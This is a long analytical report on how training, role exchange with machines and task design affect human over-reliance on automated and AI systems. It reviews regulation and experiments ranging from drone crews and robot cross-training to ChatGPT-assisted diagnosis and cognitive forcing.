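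A UN expert group has been drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Under *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), operators and the chain of command should receive "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" so that they understand a weapon's capabilities, limits and expected effects. That wording may change. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a later draft from June 2026 and a final report. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) notes that the final report sets out only "elements for an instrument". In November 2026 governments agreed to spend two years developing the instrument itself. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they have not decided whether it will be binding.

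The European Union's AI Act is binding, but lawmakers have recently weakened its general training duty. Article 4 used to require organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The European Commission proposed removing the duty, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but lawmakers kept a milder version. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller ones in particular. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have only had to take measures that support AI literacy. The new article, quoted in the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's guidance *AI literacy*, does not oblige organisations to guarantee any individual's level.

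The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers of high-risk systems, such as certain software for hiring or policing, to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. A supplier might try to do this with a manual or an on-screen notice instead of a course. The European Commission's *Article 26* addresses training more directly by requiring organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article applies yet. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

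All these rules assume that people who know a system's limits will follow fewer of its wrong outputs. But training can have that effect just by making people reject more outputs overall, so researchers also need to count how many correct outputs they reject.

### Being told that a system can fail

The simplest training is a warning, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the later flight experiment by Skitka's team, a lesson on automation bias helped students only with commission errors. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) tested explicit training about automation bias on professional flight crews and found no effect.

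The pilots may have had little to learn from the lesson, since professional pilots already know that instruments and computers sometimes fail. A general warning also leaves out what an operator most needs to know, which is when the system is likely to fail. A radiologist who learns that her software misses 5 per cent of tumours still doesn't know which scans to look at again, but she would if she learned that most of the misses are in dense breast tissue. In Lee and See's terms, the percentage alone changes her overall trust in the software, while the detail about dense tissue lets her adjust her trust to each case.

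This may also explain why the students' results differed between the two kinds of error. A recommendation from the computer gives a person who remembers the warning an obvious moment to apply it, but nothing prompts her to remember it when the computer is silent.

### Practising with the failures

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, the aid gave one group wrong diagnoses, while the other group was only told that it could be wrong. Afterwards the researchers recorded which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis, and compared these with the readings needed to verify it.

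The people who had experienced failures checked more, but still less than they should have. This is good evidence about complacency because the researchers measured checking directly rather than inferring it from mistakes.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about commission errors. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked less, so better checking should prevent some of these errors, but 24 people are too few to show whether it did. If each person faced one wrong diagnosis, and four of the 12 people in one group followed it but none of the 12 in the other did, the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.09 on Fisher's exact test).

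Checking more doesn't always help either. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, used similar tasks and found that some people who followed wrong advice had not opened all the relevant readings. Others had seen the contradictory reading and discounted it, or had looked at it without taking it in. Practice with failures should mainly help the people who would not have looked. People who discount a contradictory reading, such as a falling pressure gauge, probably need to know more about the plant.

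The same researchers found that experiencing a failure affected people more strongly than experiencing an aid that worked. This is encouraging for training, since a few bad experiences in a course might outweigh many good ones. But an operator whose system fails once in several thousand outputs will have thousands of good experiences for each bad one, and a laboratory study can't run long enough to reproduce that.

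*Experience of automation failures in training* (Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell, 2016) tested people after a longer gap. The researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated industrial process with an automatic system for repairing faults. The system always worked for some trainees, detected faults but misdiagnosed them for others, and failed to detect faults for the rest. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with a system that failed in both ways.

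Participants who had trained with missed faults were very prone to automation bias when the system gave a wrong diagnosis. This makes sense if they had learned only that the system could miss faults, since they had never seen it report one incorrectly. Their training did not carry over to a different kind of failure, even within the same simulation. The differences in trust that the training had created also disappeared during the test, as everyone gained experience with the same system.

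Misdiagnoses led to many more operator errors than missed faults did. One would expect the opposite, because it is hard to check that nothing is wrong when the computer reports nothing. A likely reason is that a fault in a process plant shows up on the gauges whether or not the computer reports it, while a wrong diagnosis gives the operator a ready explanation for the gauge readings. Radiologists have no comparable instruments to show them a tumour that their software has missed, so it would be risky to conclude that omission errors matter less in general.

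Practice with system failures therefore has to include the kinds of failure that operators will meet, which is difficult when the software keeps changing. An analyst who has practised spotting invented references may be no better at noticing that a chatbot's summary leaves out the most important document. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its Patriot courses, and the same problem could limit how well those courses work.

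### A drone crew with a person posing as the computer

Training may also change how people feel about a system without changing how well they work with it. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 30 crews of three flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. In each crew, one participant planned the route, another operated the camera, and both exchanged text messages with a pilot they believed to be a computer program. The pilot was really a member of the research team in another room, who followed a script so that the "program" could fail in the same ways for every crew.

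Training consisted of half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. Ten crews learned only how to do their jobs. Another ten also learned about the pilot's limits. Their slides said that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that the crew would need to be persistent with it. During their practice mission, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher told the crew to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

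The last ten crews trained in communication. Their slides encouraged them to share essential information, and the pilot set an example by asking for missing photograph details after 20 seconds instead of 60 and by sending its own information earlier. This was meant to give crews a habit they would keep when the pilot went back to its usual pace.

All the crews then flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no failures, and each of the others had two. In some failures, the pilot misunderstood messages, set the wrong speed and altitude or, in a simulated hijacking, flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. In others, equipment failed, so that a crew member lost flight data, for example, or could no longer send messages to the pilot.

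| Compared with ordinary training | Training on the pilot's limits | Communication training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | No better | Better |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No better | No better |
| Photographing targets efficiently | No reliable difference | Better |
| Sharing information before anyone asks | No reliable difference | Better |
| Trust in the pilot at the end, one question | Higher | No reliable difference |
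| Trust in the pilot, longer questionnaire | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Crews that had learned about the pilot's limits trusted it about as much after the fifth mission as after the first. Johnson and colleagues infer that the training had prepared them for failures, so each one was less of a shock. That may be right, but the effect appeared only in answers to one statement, "I trusted the pilot", and not in the longer questionnaire on its ability, integrity and goodwill. It is also unclear whether the steadier trust was better calibrated. The pilot had failed several times by then, and the researchers did not separately measure how much trust it deserved.

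Steadier trust did not help the crews who had learned about the pilot's limits to overcome more failures. The communication-trained crews trusted the pilot less than those crews did, but they did better than the control group when it failed. To correct a misunderstanding, a crew had to keep sending the pilot accurate information, and the communication-trained crews had practised something similar.

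The benefit did not extend to equipment failures. When the link between the photographer and the pilot failed, a crew member had to think of sending the message through the navigator. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the communication training had crews practice one routine but not how to change it. Earlier research had found that deliberately disrupting the routines of all-human teams during training prepared them for unfamiliar conditions, but this experiment did not use that method.

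Johnson and colleagues had predicted nearly the reverse. They expected training on limits to help with the pilot's failures and communication training to help with equipment failures. Each group had only ten crews, so this unexpected result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a course based on it. The effects lasted through more than three hours of missions, but nobody tested the crews on a later day.

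The experiment also provides little evidence on whether people learned to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Only the pilot could steer, so a crew that distrusted it could only work around the problem or give up. The hijacking came closest to testing this, because the crew had to notice that the drone was not going where the pilot said and report this to an outside contact. But the published analysis combines the hijacking with the pilot's other failures.

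### A manual or a practice flight

Few workplaces can have a researcher play the computer, so they are more likely to give employees a manual or let them try the system. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches in a surveillance game with 60 university students and staff who played video games. Each participant flew one aircraft while a rule-based program, the "agent", flew another. Together they had to identify targets and fly closer to the hostile ones to identify their weapons. Flying closer exposed an aircraft to damage, and the agent's aircraft was tougher than the participant's.

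One group read a six-page document on how the agent planned its route and made decisions, and what it was good and bad at. Another flew a practice round with the agent. The control group learned how to give the agent commands but practised without it. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes and took a three-question quiz about what the agent would do in particular situations.

| Preparation | Average score | Standard deviation | Quiz score out of 3 |
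|---|---|---|---|
| No introduction to the agent's behaviour | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |
| Six-page document | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round with the agent | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |

The scores were practically the same. Each identified target earned 10 points, so the gap between the highest and lowest averages equaled two targets. The quiz differences could also be due to chance (p = 0.37).

Preparation did change how people played. Both prepared groups were more likely than the control group to send the tougher aircraft after the weapons, a sensible division of labour that the readers adopted fastest. The control group began to discover the same strategy in later rounds, so reading gave people a head start of perhaps ten minutes. Players lost only points for their mistakes, but a crew on a real mission might not get a second or third round to catch up.

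Bowers and colleagues conclude that the readers became too cautious. Many left all the dangerous work to the agent and kept their own aircraft out of range. This typically earned about 1,300 points, 600 for identifying every target and 700 for finishing undamaged. To score much higher, a player had to finish early by identifying all the weapons too, which the agent couldn't do alone in the time available. The best players did this and earned a large bonus, but many others lost more from damage than they gained in time.

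Whether the readers were too cautious depends on the purpose. They had the highest average in the final round, and over the whole game they scored about as much as those who took more risks. Their scores also appeared to vary less, although that difference was not statistically reliable either. A game designer looking for record scores would want them to be bolder, but a commander responsible for real pilots might prefer players who reliably score 1,300 to players who sometimes score 1,800 and sometimes lose an aircraft.

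Those who had practised with the agent were more willing to let it set its own priorities, because they had seen what it did. Several people in the other groups avoided its automatic mode for the whole game because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment once points were at stake. That may have been under-reliance, which a safe practice round seems a good way to remedy. The practice group also reported more effort and frustration than the others.

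In interviews, people who had practised described what the agent did, while readers more often explained why it did it. Bowers and colleagues conclude that those who practised understood the agent less well. The quiz doesn't support that conclusion, since the two groups scored almost identically. People can learn to predict a system without being able to explain it, just as most drivers can judge their car's stopping distance without knowing how the brakes work. An operator deciding whether to step in usually needs the prediction more than the explanation.

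None of the groups predicted the agent very well. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give an average score of 1.5, which is what the control group scored. One question asked whether the agent would favour an area with six more targets than the others. The correct answer was no, because the agent's rule required a difference of at least seven. Only 45 per cent of the readers got this right, although their document described how the agent made decisions. Most participants found the document's formulas too complicated to use during play. An accurate manual of this kind could still leave most operators with a wrong mental model of the system.

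The agent made no labeling errors during the game, so the experiment concerns how people divide work with a system, not how they handle false outputs. All rounds took place on the same day, and no participant encountered a new kind of failure.

### Lessons about AI in general

These experiments trained people on one particular system. Article 4 allows much more general lessons, and the Bundesnetzagentur suggests covering basic terms, the history of AI and its overall risks before training for specific roles. General knowledge may transfer poorly to a particular system. Among the prepared players in the surveillance game, those with experience of AI scored 1.45 on the quiz, compared with 2.11 for those without. The groups were small, but Bowers and colleagues suspect that experienced people expected the agent to behave like systems they already knew.

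In *Short AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned students in their last year of secondary school to a control group or to read a short, general text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted wrong recommendations 52.1 per cent of the time. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this, but it did lead students to ignore more of the correct recommendations. They had become more sceptical without getting better at judging the answers.

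The lesson gave students a reason to doubt ChatGPT but taught them no mathematics, and a student who can't solve a puzzle has little to go on when judging ChatGPT's solution. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. Some participants took a tutorial and were then tested on cases like those the model had learned from and on unfamiliar kinds of case. A tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance on the unfamiliar cases, but only among people who were already fairly good at the task.

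This is one of the few results in which training helped people with errors outside a system's normal range. It also suggests that employers may protect a new claims handler from wrong outputs better with a day of training on recognising forged invoices than with a day on how neural networks work.

Feedback on errors can help too, but its effect depends on how people rated their own ability beforehand. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave some of their 249 participants a tutorial that corrected their view of their own ability and showed that the AI could be wrong. Participants who overestimated themselves had been relying on the AI too little, and the tutorial helped them rely on it more appropriately. It could make reliance worse among those who underestimated themselves. If a company gave this tutorial to all its staff, the average result might therefore show no effect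 even though some had benefited and others had been harmed.

Shaw and Nave's combination of feedback and money produced the clearest recent improvement, reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance. But the feedback continued throughout the test, so the experiment doesn't show that people would keep the benefit after a course ended and the feedback stopped.

Longer courses do not fully prevent over-reliance. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors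 scored 73.3 per cent on average, while the others scored 84.9 per cent. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, scores on the three faulty ones fell by about 23 percentage points.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. The trial does show that completing a course, even one of 20 hours, doesn't prove that an organisation's staff will catch errors.

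The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related argument that the EU Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address system design and context of use as causes of automation bias. A doctor who understands automation bias may still follow a wrong recommendation if she has four minutes for each patient and the test results are three screens away.

The Bundesnetzagentur advises organisations to record what their courses cover, how long they last and who attended, and to evaluate regularly whether the courses met their objectives. These evaluations could show whether training works. For example, a hospital could randomly choose which doctors take a course first. Some months later, it could give all the doctors a mix of right and wrong outputs from the software they use, including kinds of error the course did not cover, and count how many of each they accept.

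Such a test would need more people than most of these experiments had. If the course cut the share of wrong outputs that doctors accepted from 60 to 45 per cent, and each doctor saw only one wrong output, the hospital would need about 170 doctors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Showing each doctor several wrong outputs would reduce that number, but showing too many would teach them to expect errors, which is itself a form of training.

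## Experiments in which people and machines exchange roles

People can also learn about a system by doing its job for a while. In the surveillance game, Bowers and colleagues let some people practise beside an agent, but nobody took the agent's place. The idea of exchanging roles comes from research on human teams, where several experiments support it. Much less is known about exchanging roles with a machine, and the best-known trial measured how smoothly people worked with a robot, not whether they noticed its mistakes.

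### Cross-training in human teams

*Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) lists three forms of cross-training. Team members hear about a colleague's job (positional clarification), watch the colleague do it (positional modelling), or do it themselves (positional rotation).

Doing a teammate's job can correct misunderstandings that nobody knew a person had, while a briefing covers only those its writer thought of. Suppose the photographer on a drone crew keeps sending the pilot a new altitude at the last moment. She could learn from a briefing to send it earlier, and she could see the pilot hurry if she watched him. If she flies the drone herself, she finds out how long a climb takes, what else the pilot is doing at that moment, and which of her messages are no use to him.

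Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996), in *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, randomly assigned 80 male students to receive cross-training or not, and to work under a high or low workload. Cross-training improved teamwork, communication and performance. The results did not support the researchers' prediction that its effect would depend on workload.

Two years later, a larger experiment did find such a difference. *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Blickensderfer, 1998) studied 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task. Members who had exchanged roles knew more about one another's jobs, but the training mattered only when workload was high. The researchers suggest that cross-training lets teams coordinate without talking. That would explain the result, since people with time to spare can ask a colleague what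 she needs. It doesn't explain why Volpe and colleagues found no such pattern.

Marks, Sabella and colleagues (2002), in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, studied how cross-training helps teams. In two experiments using computer simulations, with 45 and 49 teams, cross-training gave team members more similar mental models of how they should work together. Sharing these models was linked to better coordination and, through it, better performance. The experiments gave inconsistent results on how deep the training had to go, so it is unclear whether people need to do a colleague's job or would benefit as much from hearing about it or watching it. Nikolaidis and Shah read the earlier research as favouring rotation.

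Cross-training may not be the best kind of team training. *Testing Three Team Training Strategies In Intact Teams* (Salas, Nichols and Driskell, 2007) combined the results of earlier studies and found a small-to-moderate benefit from team training overall. It concluded that the best training seems to teach teams to change how they coordinate. *Training adaptive teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) compared cross-training with perturbation training, which deliberately disrupts a team's routines. *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition* (ASU News) reports that 26 teams flew nine simulated drone missions, three of which tested how well they adapted to new situations. Teams with perturbation training did better in two of the three.

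These experiments concern how well a team works together, not how well its members catch each other's mistakes. Good teamwork could even make mistakes harder to catch, because a team that coordinates without talking has fewer chances to notice that somebody is wrong. The adviser on the Vincennes failed to check an altitude because he had good reason to trust the man who reported it.

### How the robot learned from the exchange

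Nikolaidis and Shah adapted rotation for a person and an industrial robot. The person places screws in three positions and the robot drills them. Some people prefer to place all three screws before any drilling starts, while others want the robot to drill each screw before they place the next.

The robot's program divides the task into states, such as "screw A placed, nothing drilled". It keeps two tables. One gives the probability of each thing the person might do next, and the other gives a value to each action the robot could take. From these the program calculates a policy, which is the robot's best action in every state, with later rewards counting for a little less than immediate ones. (Computer scientists call this arrangement a Markov decision process.)

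Training then repeats the same steps:

1. In the forward phase, the person and the robot do their own jobs. The program records what the person does in each state and updates the probabilities.
2. In the rotation phase, they swap. The person drills, and the program places the screws, choosing each placement at random according to the probabilities it has recorded.
3. Whenever the person takes an action in the robot's role, the program adds a fixed amount *r* to the value of that action in that state: new value = old value + *r*.
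4. The program recalculates the policy, and the next round begins.

Suppose a participant wants the robot to drill each screw while she places the next, but the robot starts out waiting until all three are in place. In the rotation phase, she drills screw A as soon as it appears. This adds *r* to "drill A" in that state and nothing to "wait", so if *r* is large enough, the robot will drill at that point in the next round. The forward phase alone could not have taught the robot this, because it records only what she does with the screws, not what she wants done with the drill.

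To measure how well the robot could predict the person, Nikolaidis and Shah used entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a single state, it is:

uncertainty = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each possible human action and Σ means adding up over all of them. Suppose the program begins as if it had already seen the person start once with each of the three positions. Each then has a probability of one-third, and the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the person now starts with position A seven times in a row, the counts become 8, 1 and 1, and the probabilities become 80, 10 and 10 per cent. The uncertainty falls to:

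−(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.92 bits

To calculate the uncertainty for the whole task, the researchers averaged it over all the states, giving more weight to those that occur more often. If half the steps happened in the state above and half in a state where the person had only one possible action, the average would be 0.46 bits.

A low figure means only that the person is predictable, not that they are doing the task correctly. The figure would be close to zero even for someone who always put the screws in the same wrong holes in the same order.

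### The place-and-drill trial

The trial had 36 participants, recruited from MIT. Each first described how they wanted to do the task, and the researchers deliberately gave the robot a different starting policy. They then randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of training in a virtual workshop. One group exchanged roles with the robot, while the other always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, a standard way for a person to train a robot. After three rounds, everyone did the task with a real robot arm called Abbie.

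| | Exchanged roles | Rated the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling actions that matched the person's preference | 96% | 75% |
| Time when person and robot moved at once | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (out of 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |

The times come from the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the last one, because other preferences involve more waiting by design. In the group that exchanged roles, the person and the robot moved simultaneously for 71 per cent longer. The paper also reports that this group spent 41 per cent less time waiting, but the averages imply 29 per cent less. The 41 per cent figure probably comes from the reverse comparison, since the group that rated the robot waited 41 per cent longer than the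 other. Among the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout, the robot's uncertainty about the person also fell further for those who exchanged roles.

These are large differences for such short training, and the analyst who timed the videos did not know which group each person was in. But the trial may mainly show that a demonstration teaches a robot more than a rating does, an advantage for role exchange that has little to do with what people learned. If a robot can drill any of three screws or wait, a "bad" rating rules out only one of those four actions, while a demonstration shows it the right one immediately.

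Shah, however, told MIT News that people who switch roles are better able to adapt to the robot and learn what it is likely to do, and that she and Nikolaidis thought this human adaptation produced the better teamwork. Her view fits the people who waited because they weren't sure what Abbie would do next, but others waited because the robot had not learned what they wanted. *Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing* describes one participant from the rating group who waited for Abbie to drill, gave up, and placed all the screws without it. Knowing more about robots would not have helped him much, because his robot had learned the wrong policy.

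Swapping the robots after training would show whether the people or the robots had done most of the learning. Someone who had exchanged roles with a robot would trade robots with someone who had trained theirs by ratings, and both would want the task done the same way. The advantage should stay with the people who exchanged roles if people had done most of the learning, and move with the robots if the robots had.

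### What the higher trust could mean

The people who exchanged roles trusted Abbie more, and some of that extra trust was probably warranted because their robots did what they wanted more often. But the researchers never made Abbie drill the wrong screw to test who would notice.

As an illustration, if every mismatch with a person's preference counted as an error, the robots in the role-exchange group would make 4 errors in 100 drilling actions and those in the rating group would make 25. If people in the role-exchange group were more trusting and missed half of the errors, while those in the rating group missed a fifth, the role-exchange group would miss 2 errors and the rating group 5, so role exchange would look like a success. But if both groups supervised the same robot and it made 10 errors, the role-exchange group would miss 5 and the rating group 2. The training would have made people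 worse at supervising the robot, even though the first comparison favoured role exchange.

The measures of smooth teamwork are just as ambiguous. Some of the people who had rated the robot stood back while the real arm was moving. Nikolaidis and Shah suggest that role exchange may reduce fear and tension. But standing back is also sensible near a heavy machine if you can't predict its next move. A worker who reaches in while the arm is moving saves a few seconds but may lose a finger if the robot makes a mistake.

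Later work on the method mostly concerned the robot's side. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) reported the same advantages over training by ratings and discussed using the robot's uncertainty to detect human errors as they happen. The manufacturing paper shows how this might work through the cases of six participants who changed strategy or were otherwise inconsistent. One had trained by placing the screws in the order C, B, A, but with the real robot she used A, B, C without realizing it, and the robot's uncertainty rose sharply. Another changed the order on purpose to see how the system would respond. An observer cannot tell from a rise in uncertainty whether the person slipped or chose to change, or whether the robot is making a mistake.

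Nikolaidis also found in his 2014 thesis, *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques*, that the policies the robot learned were not robust when people changed their behaviour after training. He developed another method to deal with this. Until a method like it is in use, a worker could finish training with well-founded trust in a robot and later over-rely on it just because her own habits had changed.

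### Exchanging roles with AI teammates

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report, concluded that researchers still had to find out whether cross-training and other methods from human teams would work with AI. It also recommended training teams with both accurate and inaccurate AI, and noted that little was known about how training affects trust. No published trial yet appears to have randomly assigned people to exchange roles with an AI system and then counted how many wrong outputs they accepted. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of research in which people and machines adapt to each other, lists studies with outcomes such as team performance, communication and mental models.

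The closest recent experiment let people choose their own role. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), Nargund, Caetano and colleagues had 21 members of a chess club play a game with an AI partner. On every turn, one partner named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other chose the move. The player decided which role to take each time. The AI played like an intermediate club player and made human-like errors. The players ranged from novice to advanced and were not told how good the AI was.

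Players changed roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. Some used the choice to test their partner. One player, whose piece was under attack, let the AI name the piece to move, to see whether it would choose to move the threatened one to safety. This is a good way to check a system because he already knew the right answer and had little to lose by asking. A radiologist could do the same with a scan she has already diagnosed.

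Other players drew strong conclusions from very little evidence. One lost a knight to an early AI move and spent much of the game limiting what the AI could do. Another became convinced that it was making bad moves on purpose. A third said he had no time to judge the AI's moves and kept relying on it in case it had calculated further ahead than he had. If a partner blunders on 5 per cent of its moves, about 40 per cent of players will see a blunder in its first ten moves and the rest will see none, so people with identical partners can easily form opposite opinions of them. Role exchange therefore has to last long enough for people to see a fair sample of what the system does.

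Moves were also worse just after a change of role. The researchers estimated that the expected loss of position was about 29 per cent greater than on turns when players kept their role. Changing roles may have interrupted the players' plans, or players may have switched because they were already in trouble. Positions before a switch were not measurably more critical than others, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. The AI chose the final move on many of these turns, so the players were not responsible for the whole loss. The experiment had no group with fixed roles, and it did not test whether players ended up with an accurate idea of how good the AI was.

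### When a person cannot do the machine's job

A person can place screws or drill them, but many automated systems do work that no operator could take over. Suppose software searches 5,000 satellite images for missile launchers. At 30 seconds an image, a person would need almost 42 hours to do the same search, and the launchers would probably have moved by then.

She could do a small part of it. Two hundred images would take 100 minutes, but a random 200 would have about an 82 per cent chance of containing no launcher. The trainers would have to add some and remind her how rare launchers really are.

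A more serious problem is that people and software find different things difficult. A launcher under a camouflage net might be hard for an analyst to see but easy for software that uses infrared. One in an unusual colour might be obvious to her but unlike anything in the software's training data. If she assumes that the software struggles where she does, she will check the netted launchers carefully and accept the oddly coloured ones without checking. After doing the job herself, she therefore needs to look at the software's answers to the same images, including the ones it got wrong.

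It would also help to give the analyst only the information the software has. Software that processes one image at a time cannot detect that a wall has appeared since last year. If she has to classify a compound from a single undated picture, she will quickly discover how much she normally relies on older ones. She will then know what the software's label leaves out, and she may be less inclined to treat it as the result of a full review. The same approach works for a chatbot's summaries. She could spend an afternoon summarizing a 30-page report herself and comparing her version with the chatbot's, which might show her what it tends to omit.

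If a person cannot do even a sample of the software's job, she could predict its output instead. Before the software displays its label, she says what she thinks it will be and why. She then finds out whether she was right, which directly trains her mental model of the software. This is a weaker exchange of roles, because she can learn to predict a label without learning whether it is true.

The machine can also check the person. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended answers with one that acted as a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate consistently reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, perhaps because it led people to question even correct predictions that they agreed with. The recommender had the opposite effect. A third role, in which the AI acted as an analyser, reduced both errors, but only when the AI's performance was low.

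### A trial that would test role exchange

A useful trial would have to keep the software the same for everyone, so that any difference between the groups came from the people. In Nikolaidis and Shah's experiment, the robot changed during training, so its improvement could not be separated from the person's.

In one possible experiment, researchers randomly assign image analysts to three groups with equal training time. The first group labels 200 images using only the information the software has, then sees the software's label and the correct answer for each. The second group sees the same images, software labels and correct answers, but only accepts or rejects the software's labels. The third group takes an ordinary course on the software and its known faults. The comparison between the first two groups matters most. Both see the same failures, so if the first group does better, the benefit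 comes from exchanging roles and not from learning that the software can be wrong.

A week later, and again after three months, everyone checks 200 new outputs, 20 of them wrong. Ten of the errors are launchers the software missed and ten are false alarms, and half of each type resemble errors from the training. The analysts can open extra images before they decide, and the researchers record which ones they open. Nobody exchanges roles during the test. Returning manual control to an operator during ordinary work is a different intervention, and including it would make the result hard to interpret.

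The main results would be the share of wrong outputs that people accept and the share of right ones that they reject. If role exchange led people to accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more right ones, its value would depend on whether the next step after a flagged launcher is to take another picture or to fire.

Two further tests would help explain the result. In one, the analysts would classify some images without the software, and in the other, they would predict its labels. If the first group has become better at classifying images but no better at predicting labels, the exchange has mostly taught them the task, and an ordinary course on recognizing launchers might do as well. If they predict the labels better, they have learned something about the software. A trust questionnaire would also be useful, mainly to find out whether analysts who trust the software more accept more of its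 wrong outputs or only more of its right ones.

The trial would need only about 41 analysts in each group to detect the improvement for which the hospital needed about 170 doctors, because each analyst sees 20 wrong outputs instead of one. This assumes that the analysts differ moderately from one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.2). The trial could need more analysts to detect a small increase in the rejection of right outputs, or to examine missed launchers and false alarms separately.

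Repeating the test after a software update would also be useful. The National Academies point out that training needs constant reassessment when an AI's abilities keep changing. If the new version failed in different places, analysts who had exchanged roles with the old one could do worse than those who had taken the ordinary course, and would need to exchange roles again with each new version.

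## Experiments that change the task or the display

Training relies on operators to apply what they have learned, while the system presents its outputs as before. An employer can instead change the task, for example by hiding the output until the operator has given an answer, or change the display, for example by adding an explanation or a confidence score. These changes reach everyone who uses the system, including people who missed the training. However, many of them only make people follow the system more or less often, which helps only if it shifts decisions towards whichever is more accurate, the person or the system.

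### Answering first, waiting or asking

People who have already seen an answer tend to look for reasons to agree with it. If they work out their own answer first and it differs from the system's, they know that one of the two is wrong, and they have already done much of the thinking needed to find out which.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, to AI advice. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Participants chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75 per cent of the time.

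In some designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence score. In three others, which used cognitive forcing, participants answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two of the designs.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
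|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both ingredients right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both ingredients right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced over-reliance on the AI when people chose which ingredient to remove, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. For the full answer, the share who followed the AI's wrong suggestion fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

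Overall accuracy did not improve either, and the averages suggest this is because people did worse with cognitive forcing when the AI was right. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, then on the rest, people must have removed the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time when its suggestion appeared immediately, but about 67 per cent of the time with cognitive forcing. This loss is small and may be due to chance, but it applies to three times as many questions as the gain when the AI was wrong.

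The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, although the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. If they work equally well, a button has the advantage of taking much less time than a 30-second wait, which adds up to 50 minutes over 100 decisions. Answering first can take far longer. A claims handler who needs two minutes to review the software's assessment and ten minutes to make her own could review 240 claims in an eight-hour day, but only 40 if she had to assess each one first.

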